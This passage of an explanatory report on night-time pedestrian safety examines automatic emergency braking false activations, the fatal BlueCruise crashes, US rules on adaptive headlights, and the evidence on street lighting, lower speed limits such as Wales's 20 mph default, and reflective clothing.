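Regulators that test mainly for missed detections can push carmakers towards such tuning. FMVSS 127 requires a car to avoid the test vehicle or dummy in every run, and NHTSA (2024) refused carmakers' requests to allow contact at low speed or to pass a car that succeeds in five runs out of seven. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade body, pointed out that in NHTSA's own tests the moment of braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds of time to collision, or about 4 m at 62 mph. To pass every run, a carmaker must therefore set its system to brake somewhat earlier than it otherwise would, when the evidence of a hazard is weaker.

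The standard also has two tests for unneeded braking. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those road crews lay across trenches; the plate gives a strong radar echo. In the other, it drives between two parked cars. Both take place at 50 mph, and the car fails if the system adds 0.25 g or more of braking (about 2.5 m/s²) to whatever the driver is applying.

Both test scenarios are sensible because each imitates a known cause of confusion, but two scenarios can't represent the variety of an ordinary drive. Neither includes the shadows that Tesla drivers described, or a harmless object that looks like a pedestrian, such as a post or a bin by an unlit road. A few track runs also can't show how often rare events happen. To show with 95% confidence that a system brakes needlessly less than once in 40 car-years, NHTSA would need about 120 car-years of driving without a false activation,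 or well over a million miles.

Only data from cars on the road could show how often false activations happen in everyday driving. NHTSA considered requiring carmakers to store data on activations, or to document how they design against false ones, as alternatives to the tests, but the rule requires neither. Stored data would have provided that rate and shown whether a carmaker had improved its results by fitting better sensors or by lowering the threshold for braking. According to IIHS figures that NHTSA cites, the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary car in every run at 43 mph rose from 10% to 56% between the 2023 and 2024 model years. That is a large improvement in missed detections, but the test can't show whether false activations also changed.

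### Drivers who switch the system off

In the illustration above, a driver who keeps a car for ten years has roughly a one-in-five chance of a false activation and a one-in-400 chance of needing the system for a pedestrian. Most drivers who ever feel the system brake hard will therefore remember it braking by mistake. Drivers who experience this more than once may think it reasonable to turn the system off, but doing so removes protection from pedestrians, who have no say in the decision.

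Switching AEB off reduces its safety benefit in proportion to the share of drivers who do so. If one driver in ten switched it off, a 27% reduction in pedestrian crashes would become about 24%. The crash studies already include this loss, because they count every car fitted with AEB, whether or not it was on.

Mach-E drivers can turn AEB off after starting the car, but it comes back on at the next start. FMVSS 127 is stricter and forbids a control whose only purpose is to turn AEB off. Carmakers asked for one, but NHTSA refused, noting that the rule already lets the system deactivate itself in certain situations. Without a switch, drivers can't give up the benefit of AEB, but their only way to stop a faulty system is to have it repaired, so the false activation rate matters more. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that NHTSA's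 administrator, in proposing to delay the rule, said the extra time would make the systems "reliable, and trusted by American drivers".

### Night crashes under hands-free driving

Drivers can also trust the technology too much. The clearest cases involve partial automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. Ford's BlueCruise, for example, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways.

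At 9:48 pm on 24 February 2024, a Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stopped Honda CR-V at about 75 mph in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later, at 3:16 am, another Mach-E in the same mode hit two stopped cars on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, killing both of their drivers. It was travelling at about 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. In both crashes, neither the driver nor the car braked. Each time, a car ahead had swerved around the obstacle moments earlier, so attentive drivers could react in time.

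The NTSB concluded that both Ford drivers relied too much on the automation. The San Antonio driver was probably looking at the navigation screen. The Philadelphia driver had been drinking and was probably using a phone. BlueCruise tracks the driver's eyes with a camera, but it gave a first alert only after the driver had looked away continuously for five seconds, and a brief glance at the road reset the timer. At 75 mph a car covers 167 m in five seconds, far beyond the reach of a low beam. The camera also could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held up in their view of the road.

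Ford's choices about false activations also contributed. Cruise control was designed to ignore stopped cars at these speeds, and the owner's manual had no specific warning about this. In Philadelphia, the combined radar and camera system detected the stopped Hyundai 0.4 seconds before impact but did not brake, because it had low confidence that the car was a threat. The Ford was by then 13 m away, and with full braking at 7 m/s² it would still have hit the Hyundai at 66 mph. To be useful, the system needed to reach high confidence several seconds sooner.

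FMVSS 127 will require cars to avoid a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph and to brake, by an unspecified amount, at up to 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that a car traveling at 74 mph would still hit the stopped vehicle at about 39 mph if it began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. A lower cruising speed would have helped too. Ford let drivers set the cruise control up to 20 mph over the posted limit even when its speed-limit feature was on, and BlueCruise worked even when that feature or automatic emergency braking was off. The NTSB has recommended that Ford require both to be on while BlueCruise is driving.

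Two crashes can't show whether hands-free driving is more dangerous than ordinary driving, and a drunk driver might have hit those cars anyway. The NTSB found that carmakers learn of crashes in different ways, so federal counts are probably incomplete. But similar cases keep appearing. WardsAuto notes that NHTSA's defects office opened its own BlueCruise investigation. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) describes another investigation into openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, after five crashes into stopped vehicles.

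A car using driver assistance can itself become an obstacle. Just after 3 am on 31 October 2025, a pickup hit a Tesla Model 3 that had stopped in a freeway lane in Mesa, Arizona, killing the Tesla's driver. *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* (Lambert, 2026) matches the crash to a federal report that lists driver assistance as engaged. A similar crash had killed a Tesla driver in Florida. Tesla redacted the reasons for the stops, according to *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026), so it's unclear whether the cars braked unnecessarily, stopped because the driver had become unresponsive, or stopped for some other reason.

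### Does AEB alone make drivers careless?

The BlueCruise findings do not apply directly to AEB. Drivers using hands-free cruise control see it work every minute and gradually learn to trust it. AEB does nothing visible on almost every trip, so drivers have little experience that would get them into the habit of looking away.

Crash records offer a partial test of over-reliance. If drivers with AEB paid less attention or drove faster, they should have more crashes in conditions where the system doesn't work. Cicchino's estimates lean that way, with higher odds of a pedestrian crash with AEB on unlit roads, on the fastest roads and when turning. None of these increases is statistically significant, so the data are consistent with either no change in behaviour or a substantial one. Where AEB does work, any carelessness was too small to cancel the benefit, because the overall reduction of 25%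 to 27% was measured among ordinary drivers who were free to adapt.

### Brighter headlamps and faster driving

Simple measures can also change how people drive, and better headlamps are more likely to do so than AEB because drivers see the difference on every night trip. By the stopping formula, the Solterra driver who sees 62 m ahead on low beam can stop in time from about 46 mph, and another 10 m of seeing distance raises that to about 51 mph. A driver who responds by going 5 mph faster loses the whole gain, and a collision without braking then involves 23% more energy.

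Crash data suggest that drivers don't cancel out all the benefit of better headlights by driving faster. Brumbelow found 15% fewer single-vehicle night crashes in cars with acceptable headlights than in cars with poor ones, and that figure already includes the effect of any extra speed. If drivers did go faster, the reduction would have been larger at unchanged speeds.

Pedestrians may fare worse than these figures indicate. Lane markings and road signs reflect light well, so brighter headlights make the road ahead look clear and may encourage drivers to speed up, but they make a person in a dark coat visible only a little sooner. The evidence that better headlights prevent pedestrian crashes is too weak to rule out this effect. Lower vehicle fronts carry less of this risk because they don't improve the driver's view of the road, so they give little reason to speed up.

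## Can headlights that adjust themselves give more light without more glare?

A fixed low beam has to work for every load, road and passing car, so it is always a compromise between lighting the road for the driver and limiting glare for other people. Automatic levelling, high-beam assist and the adaptive driving beam adjust the light as conditions change.

### Automatic levelling

Sensors on the suspension measure the body's height above the axles, and a small motor tilts the lamps to cancel any slope. On a car with 2.7 m between its axles, a 5 mm error in that measurement shifts the aim by about 0.1 degrees. Without correction, a full boot can shift it by a degree.

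Because the sensors compare the body with the axles, they can't detect a slope in the road. Yet in tests described in the Federal Register (2022), NHTSA's engineers found that a car's pitch strongly affected the glare they measured, and that the pitch came mostly from waviness in the track surface, not from acceleration or bouncing. Levelling also can't detect a lamp that has worked loose in its mounting, because the sensors measure the car and not the beam. It would therefore fix only some of the badly adjusted headlamps that the Darmstadt researchers found.

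When the motor fails, the lamp usually stays where it was. If it sticks while the car is empty, the next heavy load will tilt the beam up into oncoming drivers' eyes. If it sticks while tilted down by a degree for a full boot, the beam will be too low once the boot is empty. A lamp 0.66 m above the road would then light the surface for 24 m instead of 66 m, and the driver might not know why the road looked dark.

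### Levelling compared with a height limit

A height limit also reduces glare, but it works through the shape of the vehicle, so it has no mechanism that can fail. The table compares it with automatic levelling for a vehicle whose load tilts it up by one degree, and gives the height of the cut-off at three distances. The lamps point 1% down before loading, and the levelling is assumed to work perfectly.

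| Lamp height and levelling | 10 m | 50 m | 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.07 m, no levelling | 1.14 m | 1.44 m | 1.82 m |
| 1.07 m, levelling | 0.97 m | 0.57 m | 0.07 m |
| 0.80 m, no levelling | 0.87 m | 1.17 m | 1.55 m |
| 0.80 m, levelling | 0.70 m | 0.30 m | beam already on the road |

An oncoming driver in a low car has eyes at about 1.1 m. Levelling keeps the cut-off below that height at every distance, while lowering the lamp to 0.80 m without levelling leaves it slightly too high at 50 m and far too high at 100 m. For a low car 10 m ahead, with door mirrors at about 0.95 m, lowering the lamp keeps the cut-off below the mirrors, but levelling alone leaves it slightly too high. Levelling is therefore the better remedy for oncoming glare, and the height limit is better for glare in mirrors. A low lamp also limits glare if the levelling later fails.

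### High-beam assist

High-beam assist uses a camera to switch the whole beam between high and low for drivers who seldom do so themselves. The United States had cruder versions in the 1950s.

If the camera misses a vehicle or responds late, the other driver gets the full high beam, as they would from a careless driver. If it mistakes a street lamp for a car, the headlights switch to low beam and the driver can't see as far ahead. FMVSS 108 requires that the driver still be able to switch beams by hand if the automatic part fails.

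The crash evidence is encouraging but limited. Brumbelow cites a University of Michigan and General Motors study that linked GM's version of high-beam assist to fewer night crashes. Cars with high-beam assist often have other safety equipment, which may explain some of the reduction.

Insurance data on curve-adaptive lamps, which swivel with the steering, offer a cleaner comparison because they separate night-time claims from daytime ones. Mazda 3s with these lamps had 10% fewer night-time collision claims and 15% fewer night-time property damage claims than those with standard halogen lamps, and their daytime claims were no different. This suggests that the lamps made the difference, rather than the people who bought them. But the swivelling lamps were also HID, so the effect of the swivelling can't be separated from that of the brighter source. In a separate experiment, drivers with curve-adaptive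 HID lamps spotted a hard-to-see object on a dark, winding road about a third of a second sooner than with fixed lamps. At 40 mph, a car travels about 6 m in that time.

### How the adaptive driving beam works

High-beam assist does little on a road with steady traffic, because a single oncoming car keeps it on low beam. An adaptive driving beam darkens only the part of the beam that would hit that car. Some systems do this with a mechanical shade, and most newer ones dim individual LEDs.

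Rivian's lamps have 35 LEDs each, according to Axios' *Rivian's smart headlights outshine in the U.S* (2026). The supplier Forvia Hella makes versions with 48 to 16,000. A reporter for Mobility Engineering Tech rode behind the 48-LED and 16,000-LED versions and found that the 48-LED one made nearly as good a shadow, though with a softer edge.

The low beam still lights the shadow. When traffic fills the road ahead, the adaptive beam is effectively a low beam, and when the road is empty it is effectively a high beam. It therefore has an advantage over high-beam assist only when a few vehicles are in view.

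The American rule allows a transition zone one degree wide, or 1.7 m at 100 m, between the dimmed and undimmed parts of the beam. A pedestrian walking close beside an oncoming car may therefore get little more light than a low beam would give.

### Detection range, reaction time and hard cases

The American track test measures glare from 220 m down to 15 m on a straight road. NHTSA's 2018 proposal set a limit of 0.3 lux at the oncoming driver's eyes for distances of 120 m and beyond. Two high beams at the American maximum of 75,000 candelas each could deliver up to 10 lux at 120 m, about 35 times that limit. The real figure would be lower because the oncoming driver sits to one side of the beam's centre, but a system that fails to detect an oncoming car still causes far more glare than an ordinary low beam.

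Late detection can also cause glare. The engineering society SAE has a voluntary test that allows a system 2.5 seconds to react when a vehicle suddenly appears. Two cars approaching each other, each at 60 mph, get 134 m closer in that time. If they come into view of each other at 150 m, a system that takes the full 2.5 seconds will not dim its beam until they are 16 m apart.

On a crest, self-adjusting headlights can respond only once their camera can see the other car's lamps. Suppose the camera is 1.3 m above the road, both cars' lamps are at 0.66 m and the other driver's eyes are at 1.1 m. On an evenly curved crest where the high beam first reaches those eyes when the cars are 150 m apart, the camera first sees the other car's lamps at about 157 m. If both cars are travelling at 60 mph, the system has 0.14 seconds to respond before the beam reaches the other driver's eyes, and a slower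 system will briefly dazzle them. None of the eight scenarios in the American test includes a crest.

A typical camera covers about 25 degrees to each side, so on a bend with a radius of 100 m it can't detect a car more than about 87 m further along the road. This is less serious because headlamps send little light that far to the side. NHTSA's test includes bends, but on the tighter ones it measures glare only over the last 50 to 150 m. The test leaves out vehicles waiting at a junction, which existing systems would struggle to handle. NHTSA reasoned that glare matters less to a driver who is stopped or about to stop.

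A concrete barrier can hide a lorry's headlamps from an oncoming car's camera while leaving the lorry driver exposed to glare. If a barrier 1.07 m high stands midway between the two vehicles and the lorry's lamps are at 0.8 m, the line from the camera to those lamps meets the barrier 1.05 m above the road, just below its top, so the camera can't detect them. The line from the car's lamps to the lorry driver's eyes, at about 2.3 m, easily clears the barrier.

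A system that also recognised a vehicle's shape, or used radar, could handle some of these cases. For this reason, Toyota and the carmakers' trade body asked NHTSA to let them use real vehicles in the test. NHTSA refused, saying that lamps are the one feature every vehicle must have and that carmakers may do more than the rule requires (Federal Register, 2024). But the test fixtures have lamps and no bodywork, so a system must respond to lamps alone to pass.

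Neither the SAE test nor the American test includes a bicycle or a pedestrian. A cyclist's lamp is small and easy to confuse with a reflector, and a dazzled cyclist may steer into the kerb. Pedestrians usually carry no lamp. They may be safer if the system fails to detect them, because the high beam then shows the driver the whole person, while shading them leaves only low-beam light on their legs. Forvia Hella's system can shade pedestrians and cyclists, and the carmaker decides how much of each vehicle to shade. For pedestrians, dimming only the light that reaches the face seems the best compromise.

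A system can also dim the beam when nobody is there. Lowering the detection threshold would dazzle fewer drivers but cause more needless dimming, a trade-off similar to the one in automatic braking. NHTSA's rule has no test for needless dimming, so it requires the dimmed part of the beam to give at least the minimum light required of a low beam.

### What researchers have measured

Ian Reagan and Brumbelow of IIHS found in 2015 that, on a test track, an adaptive beam caused significantly less glare than the low beams of an SUV with HID lamps and of a sedan with curve-adaptive HID lamps. An adaptive beam also lets the driver see further. In the Solterra, the driver can see an obstacle 100 m further away with the high beam than with the low beam, and an adaptive beam should keep most of that gain outside the shadow.

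Crash data are not yet sufficient to confirm that adaptive beams save lives. Brumbelow's overview gives crash or insurance results for the simpler devices but only track results for the adaptive beam. In its 2022 rule, NHTSA declined to estimate the benefits because it could not reliably determine the target population or the effectiveness. Too few American cars have the feature for anyone to make a much better estimate now.

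### Why the United States waited until 2022

Europe has allowed adaptive beams since 2006. American lighting rules recognised only high and low beams, and most of the industry took this to exclude anything in between. In 2013, Toyota asked NHTSA to change the standard. Volkswagen and BMW later asked for temporary exemptions, which the agency refused, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Notice of denial of petitions for a temporary exemption*.

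NHTSA proposed a rule allowing self-adjusting headlights in October 2018. Of the 217 comments it received, 19 came from owners or operators of drive-in cinemas, who wanted drivers to keep manual control of their headlights. Congress ordered the agency in 2021 to allow the technology, and NHTSA issued the final rule in February 2022.

US law requires safety standards to be objective, so NHTSA could not copy the UN rules, under which an approval engineer drives the car on public roads and judges whether the beam causes discomfort or glare. The agency also found SAE's track test too lenient, and wrote its own.

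| | UN rules | SAE J3069 | FMVSS 108 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where | Public roads | Straight track | Straight and curved track |
| Other vehicles | Real traffic | Fixtures with standard lamps | Fixtures with lamps from a Ford pickup, a Toyota saloon and a Harley-Davidson |
| How glare is judged | Engineer's opinion | Lux at 30, 60, 120 and 155 m | Lux throughout a range of distances |
| Leeway | Engineer's opinion | Up to 125% of the car's own low beam | Excess glare for up to 0.1 seconds |

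The most important difference between the SAE and NHTSA tests is the leeway they allow. An adaptive beam that exceeds a limit can still pass SAE's test if it is not much worse than the car's low beam, whereas it fails NHTSA's even if the low beam is just as bad. When NHTSA ran its test on three cars using their low beams, a Ford Fusion passed, a Volvo XC90 exceeded the limits on right-hand bends and a Lexus NX300 failed several scenarios. All three had lamps that met, or that the maker had modified to meet, the existing American standard.

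Michael Larson, a General Motors engineer who chaired SAE's task force on adaptive beams, told Mobility Engineering Tech that the limits derive from lamps mounted at 620 mm, lower than on any current model. From a lamp at that height 50 m away, the eyes of a driver in a low car are 0.55 degrees above the horizontal. They are almost level with a pickup's lamp at 1.07 m, and a low beam is much brighter in that direction. NHTSA's test for adaptive beams therefore takes the lamp's height into account, while its laboratory test for ordinary beams does not. As a result, a carmaker may sell a tall truck with dazzling low beams but may not add an adaptive beam that dazzles no more than they do.

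### Did the American test slow adoption?

Carmakers say the American test is the main reason for the delay. They must certify each model separately for the American market, whereas a European approval covers the lamp and any vehicle that uses it. BMW and Audi told Axios that their existing systems need new hardware, not just new software. *How Rivian Beat Everyone to Better Headlights* (Perkins, 2025) reports that a European manufacturer's system failed "miserably" when Rivian tried it on the American test.

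IIHS, which does not sell headlights, objected to the rule, as did carmakers, which have an interest in blaming the regulator. IIHS was among twelve petitioners who asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule, and the agency rejected them all in December 2024. Brumbelow told Axios that meeting the rule would probably make a system "more complex and less effective at the same time".

Part of that loss comes from the cap on brightness. Europe allows about 200,000 candelas per lamp, while the United States allows 75,000. Since illuminance falls with the square of the distance, the European maximum gives the same light about 60% further away. NHTSA kept the lower cap because it feared that a brighter beam would cause too much glare when a system failed to detect another vehicle, which is reasonable given how bad the glare from a missed detection already is.

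The rule is hard to meet, but carmakers can do it. Rivian developed its first system in about two years, and its lighting manager, Carlos Montes, sees advantages in a clear pass mark. Tesla switched the feature on in older cars through a software update, according to InsideEVs, so not every carmaker needed new lamps. The long wait before 2022 was probably worse for American drivers than the test has been since, though the test is why so few models followed.

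### Which American cars have it

Rivian was the first carmaker to offer adaptive headlights in the US, on the revised R1T pickup and R1S SUV in 2024. They are standard on its R2, which went on sale in June 2026. Tesla offers them on Model 3, Y, S and X cars with compatible lamps, according to TechSpot's *US drivers are finally getting the adaptive headlights* (2026). In its manual, Tesla describes the system as "a convenience feature only" and leaves the driver responsible for the lights.

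Audi is the third make with working adaptive beams that meet the American rule. *Audi's New Digital Matrix Lights Project Turn Signals Onto The Road* (Carter, 2026) reports that Audi's first models to have them are the Q9 and SQ9, which dealers were due to receive in November 2026. Audi has also promised the feature on the Q7, Volvo on the 2027 EX60 and Mercedes-Benz on the 2027 S-Class. BMW is working on a system, and Porsche is still evaluating how to meet the rule.

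## What do street lighting, lower speeds, reflective clothing and lower vehicle fronts achieve?

Street lighting, lower speed limits and reflective clothing work with cars of any age, while lower vehicle fronts, like automatic braking, spread only as new vehicles replace old ones.

### Street and crossing lighting

A lamp directly overhead mostly lights the road and the top of a pedestrian's head, not the side the driver sees. A lamp slightly before a crossing, as the driver approaches, lights that side. A lamp beyond the crossing lights the road behind the pedestrian, who then shows up as a dark shape. Somewhere in between, the pedestrian and the road can be about equally bright, which makes the pedestrian hard to see even when the lamp is working properly.

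Beyer and Ker (2009), in *Street lighting for preventing road traffic injuries*, reviewed the research for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health evidence. They found no randomised trials, but 17 studies counted crashes before and after an authority installed or improved lamps. Each study compared the change with a control, either other roads or the same road by day, when lamps should make no difference. Beyer and Ker pooled 15 of them:

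| Crashes counted | Control | Studies | Change with lighting | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Other roads | 3 | 55% fewer | 71% fewer to 31% fewer |
| All | Same road by day | 11 | 32% fewer | 43% fewer to 18% fewer |
| Injury | Other roads | 2 | 22% fewer | 37% fewer to 3% fewer |
| Injury | Same road by day | 6 | 32% fewer | 39% fewer to 23% fewer |
| Fatal | Same road by day | 4 | 66% fewer | 83% fewer to 32% fewer |

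The true effects are probably smaller. If a town's junctions each average two night crashes a year and the council lights those that happened to have four last year, crashes there will tend to fall back to two even if the lamps do nothing. This is called regression to the mean. Using the same junctions by day as the control doesn't correct for it, because their daytime crashes were never unusually high, so the whole fall looks like an effect of the lamps. Beyer and Ker warn about this and rate the studies' methods as generally poor. Most of the studies also date from before 1990, when cars had weaker headlamps and street lighting made more difference.

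Wanvik's *Effects of road lighting* (2009), a much larger Dutch study, also found a benefit. It used records of 763,000 injury accidents and estimated that lighting halves the number that happen in darkness. Chance can't explain a result from so many accidents, but lit roads may also have better pavements or lower speed limits, which could account for some of the difference. The Dutch road safety institute, SWOV, notes in *Public lighting* that drivers usually behave less safely where a road seems safer, but it still considers the net benefit of lighting large.

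Lamps seem to help most at junctions and crossings. In the Cochrane review, new lamps at these places cut crashes by 47% relative to daytime crashes. New lamps along whole stretches of road cut them by 17%, which was not statistically significant. Researchers working for Washington State's transport department (WSDOT) concluded that continuous highway lighting did almost nothing to reduce night crashes.

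Brightening a road that already has lamps achieves much less than lighting a dark one. Runyan, Bassett and colleagues measured the light on main urban roads in Utah for *Effect of Roadway Lighting on Safety* (2024). Among unevenly lit roads, those averaging more than about 3 lux had 27% fewer night crashes than darker ones. An increase from under 7.5 lux to between 7.5 and 15 lux was associated with a reduction of only 1%.

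Between 2005 and 2013, Birmingham, England, installed 36,123 bright street lamps, some as replacements and some as additions. Marchant, Hale and Sadler (2020), in *Does changing to brighter road lighting improve road safety?*, compared weekly collisions in 132 areas as the new lamps were installed. They had lodged their protocol with independent academics beforehand, which makes it harder to hide a disappointing result. In an area with an average number of new lamps, collisions in darkness rose by 16%, but daytime collisions also rose by 11%, which lighting is unlikely to have caused. After allowing for the daytime rise, collisions in darkness increased by 4% (12% fewer to 23% more). Marchant and colleagues suggest that brighter lamps may have made the city less safe, but the adjusted result is equally consistent with no effect. It makes a benefit as large as the Cochrane figure of 32% very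 unlikely for this kind of upgrade.

Some British councils have cut street lighting to save money and carbon. Rebecca Steinbach and colleagues, in *The effect of reduced street lighting on road casualties and crime* (2015), studied 62 local authorities in England and Wales that had switched lamps off, lit them for part of the night, dimmed them or changed them to white light. They found no evidence that any of these changes affected night collisions. According to *Reducing street lighting doesn't lead to more road traffic accidents or crime*, a summary by NIHR, which funded the study, only 1,202 of the 161,049 night collisions happened on roads where lamps had been switched off, so the evidence on complete darkness is limited. Councils presumably also chose quieter roads for switch-offs. The statistician Kevin McConway told the Science Media Centre (2015) that the study was "not a blank cheque"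 for more of them. The study also did not count people who stopped walking after dark, which would make a dark street look safer than it is.

Newer data from Boston show how hard it is to separate the effect of street lamps from the effects of other things a city does. Peitzman, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Streetlight Placement on Trends and Disparities*, analysed 4,529 pedestrian crashes from 2016 to 2023. For every extra lamp per kilometre, the share of crashes that happened at night was 0.21 percentage points lower. That corresponds to a share of roughly 38% in a well-lit district (51 lamps per kilometre), compared with 41% in a sparsely lit one (36). But crashes fell faster in well-lit districts by day as well as by night, and the daytime difference was nearly three times as large as the night-time one. Well-lit districts may also be where the city has spent money on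 crossings and pavements. Boston also had more lamps where there had been more crashes, so some of the fall may be regression to the mean.

### Roads that are lit only on paper

Police usually record a road as lit if it has street lamps, whether or not the lamps light the place where the crash happened. Van Houten, Kwigizile and colleagues (2025), in *Examination of Lighting Practices at Crosswalks*, measured the light at the sites of fatal and serious night-time pedestrian crashes in 17 Michigan cities. Of the sites that police had recorded as lit, 64% had less than 5 lux where the pedestrian was struck. The paper cites advice that drivers need 10 to 20 lux to detect someone in good time.

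If the same share applied to American pedestrian deaths on lit roads, about a quarter of all the deaths would have happened on roads that were very dark despite having lamps. Adding those to the deaths on unlit roads gives around 60% of the total, so better lighting could help in more cases than the police categories suggest. But the Michigan team did not measure similar places where nobody was hit. If most of a typical lit road gets under 5 lux, we would expect 64% even if light made no difference. Lamps may also have changed between a crash and the measurement.

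The same team tested lights that come on when a pedestrian pushes a button, with and without flashing yellow beacons. At two poorly lit crossings, the beacons raised the share of drivers who yielded from 1% to 25% at one and from 9% to 42% at the other. Adding the light raised it to 61% and 67%, respectively. At a better-lit crossing, only 26% of drivers yielded with both the beacon and the light. At another crossing, a light without a beacon barely increased yielding, although drivers slowed by about 2 mph.

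IIHS's *Lighted crosswalks make drivers more apt to yield to pedestrians* (2024) is more favourable to lights alone. At two dim crossings in Kalamazoo, Michigan, drivers were more than three times as likely to yield with the light as without it, though even a tripled rate is low if almost nobody yielded before. The light made no significant difference at a crossing that already had 20 lux. Neither study had enough sites to count crashes.

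Crossing lights are cheap. Van Houten and colleagues put the cost of LED bars fixed beneath traffic-signal arms at $2,680 to $5,200 per site, plus $200 a year. They estimate a return of $54 for every dollar spent at a crossing that had one night-time pedestrian crash in the past ten years. This assumes that the light prevents 20% of such crashes, a figure from research on night crashes of all kinds, and that the crossing would otherwise have one crash in the next ten years. If the light prevented only 2% and the crash rate were half as high, the return would still be $2.70 per dollar. Costs depend on the site, and the bars only work well where the signal arms are close to the crossing.

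Street lamps burn out. Boston averages 43 per kilometre, or one about every 23 m, so a dead lamp leaves about 46 m between working ones, nearly the distance a car needs to stop from 40 mph. The dead lamp affects every passing driver until someone repairs it, whereas a faulty sensor affects one car. Councils also turn lamps off deliberately. Bordeaux switched many off at 1 am from January 2023 and cut its energy bill by 26%, but decided to light the streets for longer after residents complained, according to The Connexion's *Bordeaux changes streetlight hours to improve public safety*.

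### Lower speeds

Lower speeds reduce the harm when a driver sees a hazard too late. By the stopping-distance formula, a car needs 19 m to stop from 20 mph and 33 m from 30 mph. After 19 m, the driver of the faster car has not yet started to brake.

Brian Tefft, in *Impact speed and a pedestrian's risk of severe injury or death* (2013), estimated the average risk of death for an American pedestrian at 10% for an impact at 24 mph, 25% at 33 mph, 50% at 41 mph and 75% at 48 mph. Suppose a driver recognises a pedestrian in dark clothes 33 m ahead. Combining the formula with Tefft's estimates gives:

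| Speed before braking | Speed at impact | Approximate risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | car stops | none |
| 35 mph | 24 mph | 10% |
| 40 mph | 34 mph | 30% |
| 45 mph | 43 mph | nearly 60% |
| 50 mph | 50 mph | 80% |

Slowing from 45 to 35 mph cuts a pedestrian's risk of death by about five-sixths with the same headlamps. Older people are more fragile, and Tefft found that a 70-year-old faces about the same risk as a 30-year-old struck 12 mph faster. The crashes he studied date from the 1990s, before tall SUVs and pickups became common, so the risks today may be higher.

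The formula assumes that drivers obey the limit. Wales has tested this nationally. In September 2023 its government lowered the default limit on restricted roads, mostly residential streets with street lamps, from 30 to 20 mph. *Welsh road casualties fall 35% on 20mph and 30mph roads* (Browning, 2026) reports that the length of road with a 20 mph limit rose from about 870 km to 13,000 km. On 20 and 30 mph roads together, police recorded 299 collisions between April and June 2026, 37% fewer than the 477 in the same months of 2023. Casualties fell from 584 to 378.

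The limit probably did not cause the whole of that fall. According to the Welsh Government's *Road collisions and casualties continue to fall*, collisions on these roads dropped by 22% between spring 2025 and spring 2026, although the limit did not change in that time. They dropped by 19% across all Welsh roads, which implies that collisions also fell considerably on roads with higher limits. Peters (2026), in *Wales has just had its fewest spring road crashes on record*, adds that statisticians have queried South Wales Police's injury records.

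The better evidence comes from comparing Wales with the rest of Great Britain. Researchers at the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, found larger reductions in Wales, according to Highways Magazine. Deaths and serious injuries on 20 and 30 mph roads fell by 17.4% after they allowed for a new police recording system that classes more injuries as serious. *Reform wants Wales's 20mph limit scrapped* (Peters, 2026) reports that the party Reform instead cited the 1,361 people killed or seriously injured in Wales in 2025. That total is unadjusted and includes roads whose limits stayed the same.

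It is unclear how much pedestrians have benefited. The biggest fall in casualties was among drivers and passengers, with around 400 fewer killed or injured in 2024–25 than in 2022–23, according to Nation.Cymru's *Biggest fall in road casualties among drivers and passengers* (2026). In *Default 20mph speed limit on restricted roads* (2025), Transport for Wales said it was too early to judge the trend for pedestrians and cyclists. Drivers may also have switched to other roads. As of May 2026, the Welsh Government (2026) had not decided whether its traffic counts were good enough to use in the independent evaluation, whose second stage was due to begin in October.

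Many drivers exceed Wales's 20 mph default limit. In winter 2024/25, only 54% of vehicles at the monitored sites were travelling at 24 mph or less (European Transport Safety Council, *Wales' first full year of 20 mph default limits*, 2025). Even so, a driver who slows from 30 to 24 mph can stop in 24 m instead of 33 m. Hughes (2025), in the Daily Post, put the initial cost of introducing the limit at more than £32 million, excluding the time drivers lose.

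The Welsh results come mostly from streets with lamps, where traffic was already fairly slow, but the worst of the night problem is on other roads. In Britain, 60% of road deaths in 2024 happened on rural roads, according to the Department for Transport, and in the United States pedestrians die mostly on faster roads. Cutting a 45 mph limit to 35 should save more lives per crash than lowering an already low limit, but wide, straight roads encourage speed whatever the limit. Narrower lanes and raised crossings slow drivers who would ignore a sign, though they cost more.

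### Reflective clothing

Ordinary cloth scatters light in every direction, so very little of a headlamp's light comes back to the driver. Retroreflective material contains tiny glass beads or prisms that send light back towards its source, so more of it reaches the driver, whose eyes are close to the headlamps. Standards for high-visibility clothing require the best grade to return about 330 candelas per square metre for each lux that falls on it. White cloth that reflects 80% of the light returns about 0.25, so the best grade looks roughly 1,300 times as bright.

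How bright reflective strips look depends on the angle between the headlamp and the driver's eyes, measured from the clothing. At 100 m, this angle is about a quarter of a degree in a low car and nearly a degree in a lorry. The standard requires only 25 candelas per square metre per lux at one degree, so the strips look much dimmer to a lorry driver than to a car driver. Fluorescent colours turn ultraviolet light into visible light, which helps in daylight and at dusk but does little under headlamps.

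A reflective vest is bright at night, but a driver could mistake it for a sign or a post. Reflective strips on the ankles, knees, wrists and elbows show the way a person walks. People recognise this pattern, called biological motion, very quickly, even from a few moving points of light. The strips on the legs are also where low beams light a pedestrian best.

In *Limitations in Drivers' Ability to Recognize Pedestrians at Night* (2005), Joanne Wood, Richard Tyrrell and Trent Carberry tested how clothing, headlight beam and glare affect recognition. Ten younger and ten older drivers drove round a closed road and responded when they recognised a pedestrian. They recognised only 5% of pedestrians in black when using low beams and facing glare, but all of those wearing reflective strips on their moving joints when there was no glare. Without glare, average recognition distances ranged from 0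 m, for older drivers on low beam with a pedestrian in black, to 220 m, for younger drivers on high beam with a pedestrian wearing the strips. An average of 0 m means that the drivers never recognised the pedestrian in time to respond, whereas 220 m leaves plenty of room to stop even at 60 mph.

Those extremes combine the effects of age, headlamps and clothing, so the strips alone account for only part of the gap. The drivers also knew they were looking for pedestrians. A driver who isn't expecting anyone would recognise a person later, with or without strips.

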